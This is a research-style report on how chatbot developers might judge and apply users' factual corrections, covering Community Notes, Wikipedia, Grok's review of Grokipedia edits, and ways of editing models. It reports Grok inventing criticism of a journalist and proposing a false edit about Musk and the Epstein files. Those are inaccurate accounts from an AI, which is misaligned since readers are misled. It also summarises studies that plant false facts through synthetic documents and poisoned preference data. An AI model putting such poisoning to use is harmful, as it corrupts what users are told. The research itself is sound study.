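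### The agreement rule in Community Notes

Community Notes uses its cross-partisan agreement rule instead of an average, and Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar rule for that company's platforms. X doesn't ask raters about their politics. Its software works out who usually disagrees with whom from their past ratings, which count as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The basic model predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

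$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \times f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, and the rater intercept $i_u$ is how generous the rater is. The rater factor $f_u$ and the note factor $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints. Their product raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they aren't. The note intercept $i_n$ is the note's appeal after allowing for viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note. X's published rules have long set the main model's threshold at an intercept of about 0.40. Andreou and Sirivianos add that the note factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and that the full system has further models and filters.

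In a simplified example, the overall mean is 0.30, all raters are equally generous, and everyone on the left has a factor of −1 while everyone on the right has a factor of +1. The note's intercept is then the midpoint of the two groups' average ratings, minus 0.30, and its factor is half the difference between those averages.

| Invented note | Left's average | Right's average | Note intercept | Note factor | Shown? |
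|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear correction | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.05 | Yes |
| Left-wing favourite | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.40 | No |
| True but unwelcome on the right | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.35 | −0.30 | No |
| False but plausible to both sides | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.475 | −0.025 | Yes |

If 900 of the 1,000 raters were on the left, the left-wing favourite would have a higher simple average than the clear correction (0.92 against 0.89). The rule would still reject the favourite, because extra raters on one side don't make up for the other side's disapproval. The real model is stricter than this example because it penalises large intercepts five times as heavily as large factors. It therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to a note's helpfulness.

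Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes and found that X had published only 10.85% of the notes. Among the notes they could sort by topic, X had published 27.2% of those about scams, but only 7.4% of those about elections and 6.7% of those about immigration. A developer that required this kind of agreement for every correction would therefore be slowest to correct the contested claims that most need attention.

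X can also withdraw a note after showing it, because it keeps collecting ratings. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 displayed notes from 2022 to 2024, and 30.2% later disappeared. Notes on political and health posts were more likely to disappear, as were notes on posts by left-leaning authors. Once a note became visible, raters who usually agreed with its writer gave it more support, and those who usually disagreed gave it less. A developer could avoid this by having a fixed panel vote once, before anyone outside sees the correction, and reopening the case only when new evidence arrives.

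The single scale of viewpoints also seems too simple. Andreou and Sirivianos added a second scale to the model and found that this improved its predictions of ratings held out from fitting by about 6%, while a third scale added almost nothing. They interpret the first scale as left against right and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. When they estimated raters' positions without ratings of notes on Covid or Ukraine, the second scale still helped to predict how those people rated notes on both subjects. It is therefore unlikely to be specific to particular topics, although it is less certain that it measures institutional trust than that it exists.

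The second kind of disagreement is closely tied to which notes people see. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, and 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the rejected notes may have been worse, and adding a second scale to the current rule would not get them published, since their intercepts would stay low. But a panel balanced between Democrats and Republicans could still consist entirely of people who trust official statistics, or entirely of people who don't. For disputes about vaccines or election administration, a developer should balance its panel on trust as well as party.

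### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia relies on sources and argument more than on votes. Its editors must be able to cite a reliable published source for contested material, and they must cover significant views in proportion to their prominence in such sources. Editors who disagree start on the article's discussion page. If that fails, they can ask an uninvolved editor for a third opinion, post on a specialist noticeboard, or open a request for comment, which invites the wider community to weigh in and usually runs for about a month. An uninvolved editor can then close the discussion by weighing the arguments against Wikipedia's policies. The Arbitration Committee, the site's highest panel, rules on editors' conduct and generally avoids deciding what an article should say.

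A developer could adopt several of these practices. The closing editor has to explain the decision, anyone can read the discussion, and later editors can reopen it if the sources change. Copying the whole procedure would be slow and would require volunteers willing to debate a sentence for weeks.

The most common political complaint concerns Wikipedia's list of frequently discussed sources, which editors rate from generally reliable to deprecated. Larry Sanger, a Wikipedia co-founder and one of its best-known critics, is among those who say it favours the left. The *New York Times* and CNN rank above Fox News's political coverage, and editors deprecated the *Daily Mail* in 2017. If a developer adopted the list, a correction backed only by a right-wing outlet would more often fail for lack of an acceptable source, even if it was true.

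Defenders reply that the list rates accuracy and that the outlets differ in accuracy. Community Notes offers a partial comparison, because its contributors can cite any source. Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma (2024), in *Who Checks the Checkers?*, examined the 500 most-cited groups of sources on Community Notes and found that most were left-leaning news outlets with high ratings for factual accuracy. Wikipedia itself was the second most cited source, after Twitter. So the lean can appear without an official list, but this doesn't show whether the lean reflects the outlets' accuracy or the volunteers' politics. The website ratings used in such studies also involve judgement.

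Raters seem to care about more than a source's political side. Solovev and Pröllochs found that a link to an outside source more than doubled the odds of a note being rated helpful, and that links to highly biased sources on either side did worse than links to less biased ones. For many chatbot corrections, the developer can avoid arguing about outlets by going to the original document. If a right-wing tabloid correctly quotes the budget office's forecast, the reviewer can cite the forecast directly.

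### When agreement and truth come apart

The main objection to panels and agreement rules is that people can agree on something false. In the simplified example, X would show the false note that both sides found plausible and reject the true one that the right disliked. In the rule's defense, research cited by Chuai and colleagues found that it selects high-quality notes to show, but this finding provides little evidence about the true notes X rejects.

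Rejection also has different consequences for a chatbot. A failed Community Note leaves a user's post on X without a comment, but after a failed correction the company's own product keeps giving the wrong answer. Neither side should therefore be able to veto a plain fact. If the forecast gives a jobs figure, the chatbot should give it too, even if a panel objects. Agreement between the sides is a better guide to whether an answer's wording is fair, which can't be looked up in a document.

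Another objection is that a neutral rule can have lopsided results. This is sometimes harmless, and Twitter's unequal suspensions after the 2020 election, which Mosleh describes, may be an example. Fact-checkers rated the news that users had shared, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached a similar result. Someone who dismissed the fact-checkers as biased would still have to explain that agreement. Community Notes doesn't produce equal totals either, since notes on Republicans' posts pass its agreement rule more often.

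But a neutral rule can also create a skew that the facts don't justify. Suppose a panel considers 100 true corrections that help the left and 100 that help the right. Right-wing members block 60 of the corrections that help the left, and left-wing members block 40 of those that help the right. Although the same rule applies to everyone, the developer accepts 40 corrections that help the left and 60 that help the right, so the model keeps more errors that favour the right than errors that favour the left.

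The developer can't tell this case from the harmless one by counting accepted corrections. It could instead have fact-checkers judge a random sample of the rejected corrections that help each side, using the original documents and without knowing how the panel voted. In the invented case, the fact-checkers would find more true corrections among the rejected ones that help the left than among those that help the right, and the developer could then stop sending those kinds of claims to the panel.

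## Letting a model judge corrections: the record of Grokipedia

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so a developer with thousands of reports may be tempted to let a model rule on them. xAI has done this publicly since late 2025 on Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by its model Grok. It is the largest public case of a model ruling on users' factual corrections. The reviewer's job is much the same for an encyclopedia article as for a chatbot answer, since in both cases someone reports that a passage is wrong and the reviewer decides whether to change it.

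### From a highlighted passage to a verdict

xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many of them adapted from Wikipedia. By August 2026 there were more than six million. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, presented the site as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers too liberal.

Readers can suggest changes to a Grokipedia article but can't edit it directly. They highlight some text, click "Suggest Edit" and fill in a form summarising the change (Hart, 2025, *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2*). Replacement text and sources are optional. Grok reviews the suggestion and makes any change it approves.

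DiResta and Robertson (2026) explain in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* that each suggestion is supposed to move from "in review" to "approved" or "rejected", and then to "implemented". Every article has a public log of suggestions and outcomes. Hart found in December 2025 that the log included Grok's reasons but didn't show where the text had changed, and that readers couldn't sort the log, which appeared in a tiny pop-up.

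Grok also files its own suggestions, many apparently drawn from trending topics and daily news on X. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, analysed the suggestions up to January 2026. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok's suggestions had overtaken those from users and made up more than three-quarters of the total. On 31 January, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, although a batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok approved the edit.

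### What the acceptance rates show

The Tow Center found that Grok accepted 70% of users' suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. In the first few months, Grok took a median of roughly three minutes to decide on a suggestion, while Wikipedia's editors can spend a month on a disputed sentence.

DiResta and Robertson later collected 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages. They found that before late April 2026, Grok had approved 76.5% of the factual ones. That rate probably includes Grok's own suggestions, because Grok had filed 57.8% of all the suggestions. The Tow Center's two rates, weighted for that mix, would give a lower figure of roughly 68%. But the two studies cover different periods, and DiResta and Robertson found their pages through the site's search suggestions, which favour popular articles.

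None of these figures measures how often Grok was right. If 800 of 1,000 suggestions are true, a careful reviewer who accepts 85% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones approves 700, of which 20 are false. A reviewer who approves 70% at random also approves 700, but about 140 of them are false. To tell the two apart, someone would have to check a sample of accepted and rejected suggestions against the original sources, and neither team reports having done so.

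Neither team reports acceptance rates by political direction, and nobody else appears to have published them. Coders could calculate them from the logs. Equal overall rates wouldn't show that Grok is neutral, so the useful comparison would be between true corrections that help the left and true corrections that help the right. If Grok accepted 80% of one kind and 70% of the other, a sample of about 290 of each would be enough to detect the difference four times out of five.

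Decisions about what to leave out would need a similar comparison. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok suggested adding this to her page, then rejected its own suggestion, partly because the addition would "dilute focus on notable events". That may well be good editing, but it is neutral only if Grok would also leave out a Republican's refusal of a similar interview.

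### One blog post, two assessments

The *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage discovered that his Grokipedia entry described criticism nobody had made, in articles that don't exist. Savage's *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* recounts how a reader, an experienced Wikipedia editor using the pseudonym Virginia Belmont, tried to have the entry corrected. She gave Grok a link to a blog post in which Savage had listed the errors, and asked it to confirm them and make any necessary corrections. Grok rejected the request as too vague. It also treated the post as weak evidence because Savage, the subject of the article, had published it himself and might want to counter criticism.

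Belmont then challenged a single claim. According to the entry, a *National Review* writer had accused Savage on 4 August 2020 of using selective quotes, in a 30 July article, from a former FBI lawyer's plea agreement. Belmont cited the blog post again and added a Justice Department press release, which showed that the agreement did not exist until 19 August. Grok deleted the claim. This time it called the blog post reliable because it came from the subject of the entry.

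The second request was narrower and came with an official document, so this case doesn't show that wording alone changed the verdict. But Grok's rulings on the blog post were contradictory, because Savage's authorship counted against the post in one and in its favour in the other. A written rule on what self-published sources can prove would make such reversals easier to catch.

Grok also put the burden of proof in the wrong place. It objected that no authoritative source confirmed the errors, but newspapers don't report that an invented event never happened. Belmont succeeded because the invented accusation happened to depend on a date that a document could contradict. It would be better to require evidence for the existing text. If a reviewer can't find the article that a passage describes, the reviewer should remove the passage, whatever evidence the user has supplied. This is especially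 important for contested claims, since Savage believes that Grok invented the episodes while trying hard to find conservative criticism of him.

Savage then filed requests himself and eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims. Most people would probably have given up sooner.

Hart gives another example, from Musk's page. A user asked Grok to verify a quotation linking the fall of Rome to low birth rates, and Grok rejected the request as unnecessary. It later accepted a similar request, phrased differently, and added the kind of information it had called unnecessary. The phrasing may not have been the cause, because the requests weren't identical and a model can give different verdicts on the same text by chance.

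Either way, users have a reason to keep trying. If a model wrongly accepts a false suggestion 10% of the time, and each new attempt is independent, someone who submits ten versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted ($1 - 0.9^{10}$). Real attempts would be less independent, and persistence doesn't always work. For example, Grok rejected repeated requests to understate the number of people killed in the Holocaust. A developer could remove most of the incentive to resubmit by treating reworded suggestions as one case and reopening it only for new evidence.

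### How far a model judge can be trusted

The choice of model can matter a great deal. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, gave four models the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles on 1,394 members of government from around the world. The models rated each article on a five-point scale, from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Anthropic's Claude only 25%, so the two disagreed on at least about 62% of the articles.

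Changing the instructions made much less difference. When Vlahos and colleagues removed their definition of neutrality and repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles, about 86% of the ratings stayed the same and about 4% flipped between favourable and unfavourable.

Models would probably agree more about a figure in a budget forecast than about the tone of a biography. But many reports on contested claims are about framing, and a developer that used a single model to judge them would adopt that model's threshold for bias, perhaps without realising it. Using a model to judge plain factual claims also carries some risk, since Grok often disagreed with human fact-checkers in the study of fact-checking requests on X.

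The wording changes in these cases don't show whether a confident tone or a claimed political identity would sway a model. Either might, since the model judge in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues favoured improvements in style over solutions to the user's problem. A developer can test its own judge with pairs of reports that differ in only one respect.

Suppose the developer writes 200 corrections, some true and some false, each in a hesitant and a confident version with the same evidence. If the judge accepts 24 of them only in the confident version and six only in the hesitant one, confidence has raised the acceptance rate by nine percentage points. A split that uneven would arise by chance about once in 700 tests. The developer could test the effect of political identity by adding "I'm a lifelong Republican" to one copy of each report and "I'm a lifelong Democrat" to another. Rewriting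 reports neutrally before the model judges them should prevent much of this influence, but the developer would need to check that the rewriting hadn't dropped any evidence.

### Thirteen users

A few people file a large share of the human suggestions on Grokipedia. In DiResta and Robertson's data, 13 users filed nearly 40,000 of them, or 42.6%. The most prolific user filed more than 8,000 on 4,000 pages. More than half of all contributors filed only one.

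This isn't necessarily bad. In the main experiment by Martel and colleagues, the people who flagged most were also more accurate, and the 13 users may spend their time on nonpolitical updates, such as football statistics. But they could easily tilt the suggestions toward one political side. Suppose everyone else's suggestions helped the left and the right equally, while 80% of the suggestions from these 13 users helped one side. That side would then benefit from about 63% of all human suggestions.

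The mix would also be unstable. The most prolific user filed nearly 9% of the human suggestions, so if that person lost interest, the direction of the reports could change without any change in the articles' accuracy. A developer should count reporters as well as reports, and recalculate any political breakdown leaving out each of the heaviest reporters in turn. It should still fix all the errors they find and not limit how many reports a person can file.

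Users' choice of pages was also uneven, at least early on. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) compared edits on 845 pages that had each been edited at least twice on both sites in late October and November 2025. On Wikipedia, the pages that attracted the largest share of editors were mostly about people in the news, such as Dick Cheney, who had just died. On Grokipedia, they included pages on Musk and his companies, Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin, Covid-19 and climate change. The site's novelty may explain some of this, but one would expect selective reporters to be most active on these subjects.

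### Five months without a verdict

On 24 April 2026, Grok approved 12 suggestions for the page on ChatGPT. Every later suggestion for that page was still "in review" when DiResta and Robertson published their findings in August. They found no decisions after April anywhere in their data, and no public explanation from xAI.

DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, but it had also failed to act on suggestions that SpaceX had listed its shares in June, and the page of a second-division football club had stalled too. Grok did not seem to be making hidden edits either, since none of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April showed a change in the main text. DiResta and Robertson also reject the idea that junk overwhelmed the system, because 97% of suggestions were tagged as updating information. This is weaker evidence, since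 a false or malicious suggestion could carry the same tag. Stronger evidence is that approvals continued at a normal rate until the day they stopped.

By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Users were filing an average of 216 a week, which would come to about 3,000 since the freeze. If both figures cover the same pages, roughly 10,000 suggestions were already waiting when the freeze began. So although the median was three minutes, many suggestions took weeks or never received a decision.

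The log had also changed, apparently because Grokipedia rewrote its articles in bulk on 14 March, which broke the links between suggestions and the passages users had highlighted. Many suggestions the Tow Center had recorded as accepted then appeared as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". On the page of the actress Prunella Scales, this happened to nine of ten accepted edits, even though their contents seem to be in the article. The page's acceptance rate, if calculated from the live log, would therefore be 10% instead of 100%.

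DiResta and Robertson could spot the change only because the Tow Center had kept its own copy of the data, collected from a public feed that stopped working between mid-January and early March. If the change affected political pages more than others, the false rejections would also distort later comparisons by political direction. They may have lowered the 76.5% acceptance rate too, if that figure came from the altered log.

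On 30 September, CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok was processing users' suggestions again. A day later, IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) described a new version with a redesigned page for following edits live. No acceptance figures since the restart appear to be available, and it is unclear what happened to the backlog.

The articles were still out of date in early October. In *Briefing* (Silverman, 2026), Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator reports that he checked the pages on ten countries that had changed leaders since April. Eight named the wrong head of government, including the page on the United Kingdom, which still listed Keir Starmer as prime minister more than two months after Andy Burnham took over.

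A month later, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's article about him, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". Adair, who created the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, but it was only an eighth as long. Still, he thinks Grokipedia includes useful material that Wikipedia lacks.

Errors on Grokipedia can also reach people who never visit it. One analysis cited by DiResta and Robertson found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often those of ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. If ChatGPT repeats an error from Grokipedia, OpenAI can stop using the page, but other chatbots may keep citing it until Grok accepts a correction.

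### Comparisons with Wikipedia

Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia most on contested subjects. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found that over half of its entries largely copied Wikipedia, and that the heavily rewritten ones were often about sensitive topics. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider "generally unreliable" or have blacklisted.

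According to figures quoted in DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, 85.3% of controversial pages on Grokipedia cited a "generally unreliable" source, compared with 53% on Wikipedia. For blacklisted sources, the shares were nearly 22% and 2%. These ratings are Wikipedia's own, and some critics consider them slanted to the left. They are a convenient standard but not an independent one, since Wikipedia's editors already use them to decide what to cite.

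The four models that Vlahos and colleagues used as judges rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as politically biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties and to portray those from socially liberal parties, whom Wikipedia favoured, less positively. All four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia, though Grok found the smallest difference. Their agreement on this is more convincing than any one model's count of biased articles, because those counts varied so much.

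These comparisons can't show whether users' corrections moved Grokipedia to the left or the right. *What did Elon change?* examined copies from 28 to 30 October 2025, when users had hardly had time to influence anything, so the differences it found must come almost entirely from the original text. Vlahos and colleagues studied a later version, which mixes users' corrections with Grok's edits and wholesale rewriting. Between versions 0.1 and 0.2, the average article in their sample shrank from about 15,500 words to 6,500, far more than users' suggestions could plausibly explain.

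Comparing pages that received many suggestions with pages that received few wouldn't solve the problem. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages on which Wikipedia's editors had recently been undoing each other's changes. Users also concentrated their suggestions on controversial pages, so the pages with the most suggestions might differ more from Wikipedia even if Grok had rejected all of them.

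To isolate the effect of users, researchers would need copies of each article from just before and just after each accepted suggestion, and would then code which side the change helped. The Tow Center's records and archived pages might make this possible for some articles before the rewrite of 14 March. After that date, an edit marked as rejected may still be in the article, so researchers would have to check the text itself.

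## Putting an accepted correction into the model

After a reviewer accepts a correction, the developer can change the text the model receives before answering, through the search index or the system prompt. This is easy to undo, but the new text may not affect the model's answers. The developer can instead change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. That change lasts longer but can also alter answers that nobody meant to change.

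Most of the evidence comes from experiments that plant false facts in models, because a model that starts repeating an invented fact must have picked it up from the experiment. Models probably learn true corrections more easily, since these are more likely to fit what else they have learned.

### Changing what the model reads

When removing a bad web page isn't enough to fix the jobs figure, the developer can add a short note with the right figure to the search index. The note affects only the answers for which the chatbot retrieves it, and deleting it undoes the fix.

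*Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes Intel's FLARE system, which does this automatically with users' written feedback. In the paper's example, a chatbot names Joe Biden as the current president and the user replies, "Wrong, it is Donald Trump." A language model uses the conversation to rewrite this reply as a self-contained statement that Trump is president as of 2025. It also separates factual corrections from advice about style and cleans up the wording of the original question. GPT-4o then merges entries that repeat or contradict each other, and FLARE stores each correction under its question. When a later question closely resembles a stored one, FLARE adds the correction to the material the main model reads before answering.

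On 30 trivia questions about recent events, FLARE raised the average score from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5, as judged by another model. A more realistic test used 210 comments that users of an Intel question-answering tool had left over a year on answers they marked with a dislike. Pelc and colleagues reworded 80 of the users' questions. FLARE found relevant feedback for 76 of them (95%), but the answers used it only 61% of the time. For example, one user had pointed out that a manufacturer used only two of three listed models, but the new answer still listed all three.

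FLARE doesn't check whether the user is right, so it would need an extra step before it could handle contested claims. It also gives every retrieved comment equal weight, regardless of the commenter's expertise or the comment's age. This may do little harm when engineers complain about wireless hardware, but on immigration, people who report errors selectively could fill the store with corrections that help one side, some of them mistaken. A developer could keep FLARE's design but store only corrections that reviewers have accepted, and send contradictory comments to a reviewer instead of letting GPT-4o merge them.

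A correction in the system prompt reaches every conversation, including requests for recipes, so there is room for only a few. Adding one is the quickest fix, and OpenAI did this on the night it discovered GPT-4o's sycophancy. But the model can abandon the correction when challenged. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to plant 24 false facts in a large open model, including the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F. They wrote 20 prompts for each fact and used the most convincing one. The model applied most of the facts in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, but often abandoned them when the researchers told it to rely on common sense or when a second model argued against it for four turns.

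Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that when a model goes along with a fact in its prompt, it almost always says where the fact came from. This is useful for an ordinary correction, because a reader who learns that the jobs figure comes from the budget office can look it up. A bigger problem is that the model might drop the right figure under pressure from a user who insists there would be no job losses.

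Sutradhar and Roger also trained models to treat anything in a marked part of the prompt as their own knowledge. On simple questions about facts not used in training, the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% to 86%. They see the method as a tool for research, not for public chatbots. It would suit contested claims badly because it hides the source and would make the model state a mistaken correction as confidently as a true one.

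### Changing the weights

The simplest way to change the weights is to fine-tune the model on questions paired with correct answers, but the model may learn the answers to those questions and little else. Slocum and colleagues compared training on paraphrases of a planted fact with training on many kinds of document about it, and found that variety was a major reason the documents worked better.

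That second method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes thousands of texts, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treat the fact as true, and the developer trains the model being corrected on them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 such documents per fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The resulting models used most of the planted facts in tasks and in estimates that depended on them indirectly, and defended them in arguments. The method worked less reliably for facts that contradicted basic knowledge. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the same law as false when the researchers asked it to criticise a text. A budget forecast is more like the plausible facts, for which the method worked best.

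The side effects are harder to predict. Slocum and colleagues found that without the web pages and a special tag on each document, models tended to bring up the planted fact in answers to unrelated questions. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, had the opposite problem. Their models recalled a fact when asked but didn't use it in tasks, so the researchers dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages, to make the facts more prominent. Between 2% and 10% of one model's outputs trailed off into gibberish, though another model had almost none, and a later check showed some loss of general performance. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, small models kept their scores on standard benchmarks after training on documents about a single false fact, but became much worse at telling real things from invented ones.

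True documents might do less damage, but synthetic ones contain invented details even when the central fact is true. Højmark and Scheurer found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic documents. An artificial article about the minimum-wage forecast might invent an economist and a quotation, so the developer would be training the model on many small errors to fix one. Training on the forecast itself and on accurate reporting about it would be safer.

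Direct editing skips training and instead uses software to find and overwrite the weights that connect a subject to a fact. For example, an edit could make "the optimal temperature for cake baking" lead to 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues found that a leading method, AlphaEdit, often changed one aspect of a fact and left the rest inconsistent. The test was difficult for AlphaEdit because the researchers had to break a several-paragraph story into single-sentence edits, and correcting one jobs figure is closer to what such methods are designed to do. Even so, an edited chatbot might give the new figure and then write in the next sentence that nobody would lose a job. Sutradhar and Roger also cite research showing that edits can harm a model's general abilities.

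A developer can undo any of these changes by returning to a saved copy of the model, but the model then loses everything it has learned since. Slocum and colleagues, like Højmark and Scheurer, trained a small, detachable set of extra weights on top of the original model. Detaching the weights works well for undoing one correction, but if 500 corrections share the same weights, removing one means retraining on the other 499.

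### Preference data can change facts

Preference tuning can also apply a correction by rewarding the model for the right answer and penalising it for the wrong one. Many researchers have assumed that this mostly affects tone and style. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *LLM Hypnosis*. They trained a model with seven billion parameters (weights) on 2,000 examples, of which 200 favoured planted falsehoods, some about an imaginary animal, and the rest were ordinary feedback. The model then chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and stated it in 93% of answers to open-ended questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

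These figures are an upper limit, because the researchers wrote the examples into the training data. They used small open models, a few planted claims and a simulated version of a company's feedback process. Commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test, and no established facts contradict claims about an imaginary animal. But the experiment shows that preference data can change the claims in a model's answers, and that a general ability test may not reveal the change. A developer that trains on ratings of contested answers should therefore check the claims in those answers first, as it would for written reports.

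Preference tuning is a clumsy way to correct a single figure, because the reward applies to the whole answer. If the answer with the right jobs figure is also shorter and more sceptical of the minimum wage, training reinforces those qualities too.

### Truthfulness training and political lean

Training on facts can affect political answers even when the facts have nothing to do with politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. They used three model sizes and four sets of statements on subjects such as science and everyday facts, after removing the small amount of political material they found. The models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12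 combinations of model size and training set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The lean depended heavily on the topic. If we add up the estimates that Fulay and colleagues give for each topic, the reward models favoured the left by 0.23 points on labour unions and the right by 0.15 on the death penalty. They leaned slightly right on taxes (0.03) and were almost neutral on the minimum wage (0.01 towards the left). The statements were political positions, so the experiment doesn't show that the training created factual errors. Fulay and colleagues left the cause open, and later research supports at least three explanations.

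One possible explanation is that the lean comes from quirks in the data or the test. For instance, false statements and right-leaning ones might both contain more words like "not". Fulay and colleagues checked this with a very simple model that learns only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean for only one of the four sets, the facts that language models had written. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that earlier studies may have found a left lean because their tests forced models to agree or disagree with political statements, while the model it examined gave balanced answers when allowed to hedge. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular political quiz, but whether the training data was political made no difference. These criticisms apply less to Fulay and colleagues' method, since a reward model can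 give both statements the same score.

The lean could also come from the original model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two companies' base models on identical preference data. The ones built on Meta's Llama gave higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the ones built on Google's Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love". Shrinking the difference took roughly 100,000 preference comparisons, and that still did not close the gap with a third family, Qwen. A few hundred corrections are therefore unlikely to remove this kind of lean.

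But Christian and colleagues did not measure whether models leaned left or right, and the evidence on base models' politics conflicts. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that base models' policy recommendations lean left, though less than those of finished chatbots. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found most of the political material in some training data was left-leaning. But Fulay and colleagues cite an earlier finding that base models start further right and move left during fine-tuning.

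The third explanation is that the facts favour one side. Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that any model trained to be honest and harmless must lean left, partly because denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right. This is plausible for some topics. A model that accepts the evidence on climate change will disagree more often with people who reject it, and a developer shouldn't treat that disagreement as an error.

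But "must" is too strong. The explanation fits the climate results better than the lean on labour unions, where much of the dispute is about values. It also doesn't explain why truthfulness training favoured the right on the death penalty. Much of Hagendorff's case rests on harmlessness, which he links to left-wing moral priorities. That part of his case concerns which values developers choose, so it doesn't show that true corrections help the left, and the corrected jobs figure is a true correction that helps the right.

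Researchers could narrow this down fairly cheaply by repeating the training with the labels "true" and "false" assigned at random. If the left lean remained, it would probably come from the base model. If it disappeared, the cause would be something about the true statements. The researchers could then rewrite true and false statements in matching styles to test whether wording was responsible.

Training can also change a model's political answers in ways its developers didn't expect. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer Southern ones, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers changed substantially, but mostly in similar ways and without a clear liberal or conservative lean.

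The form of the training seems to matter too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* compared training on liberal or conservative conversations with training on synthetic documents about subjects such as factory farming and the gig economy. The conversations had less effect on questions further from their subject, but they still changed the model's behaviour on a separate test of gender bias. The documents changed the tone of answers to directly related questions but not to distant ones. This is a reason to train on sources that state the fact, and to leave out the user's argument about it.

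### Choosing the least far-reaching fix

The methods differ enough that a developer needs a rule for choosing between them.

| Method | What it can affect | How to undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search source | Questions that retrieve it | Delete or restore the entry | The model may ignore it |
| System prompt | Every conversation | Rewrite the prompt | The model may give way when challenged |
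| Fine-tuning on answers | Similar questions, sometimes distant ones | Restore earlier weights | The model may learn only the wording |
| Preference tuning | Facts, tone and emphasis | Restore earlier weights | It rewards the whole answer |
| Direct editing | Often only one aspect of the fact | Restore the old values | Answers may contradict each other |
| Synthetic documents | Related tasks and estimates | Detach the extra weights or restore earlier ones | Invented details and side effects |

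A sensible rule is to use the fix that changes the fewest other answers and still corrects the error wherever users meet it. For most corrections this means starting with the search source, which especially suits outdated facts because they will change again. Adding a line to the system prompt is for urgent errors, and the developer should remove the line once another fix works.

Training is justified if the model keeps giving the wrong answer even when it is given the right page, or if many people use it without search. The developer can save such corrections for the next scheduled training run and mix in ordinary examples to keep other answers stable. Preference tuning is better suited to repeated faults in framing, such as leaving out one side's best evidence, than to single facts. Editing the model directly still seems too unreliable for contested claims.

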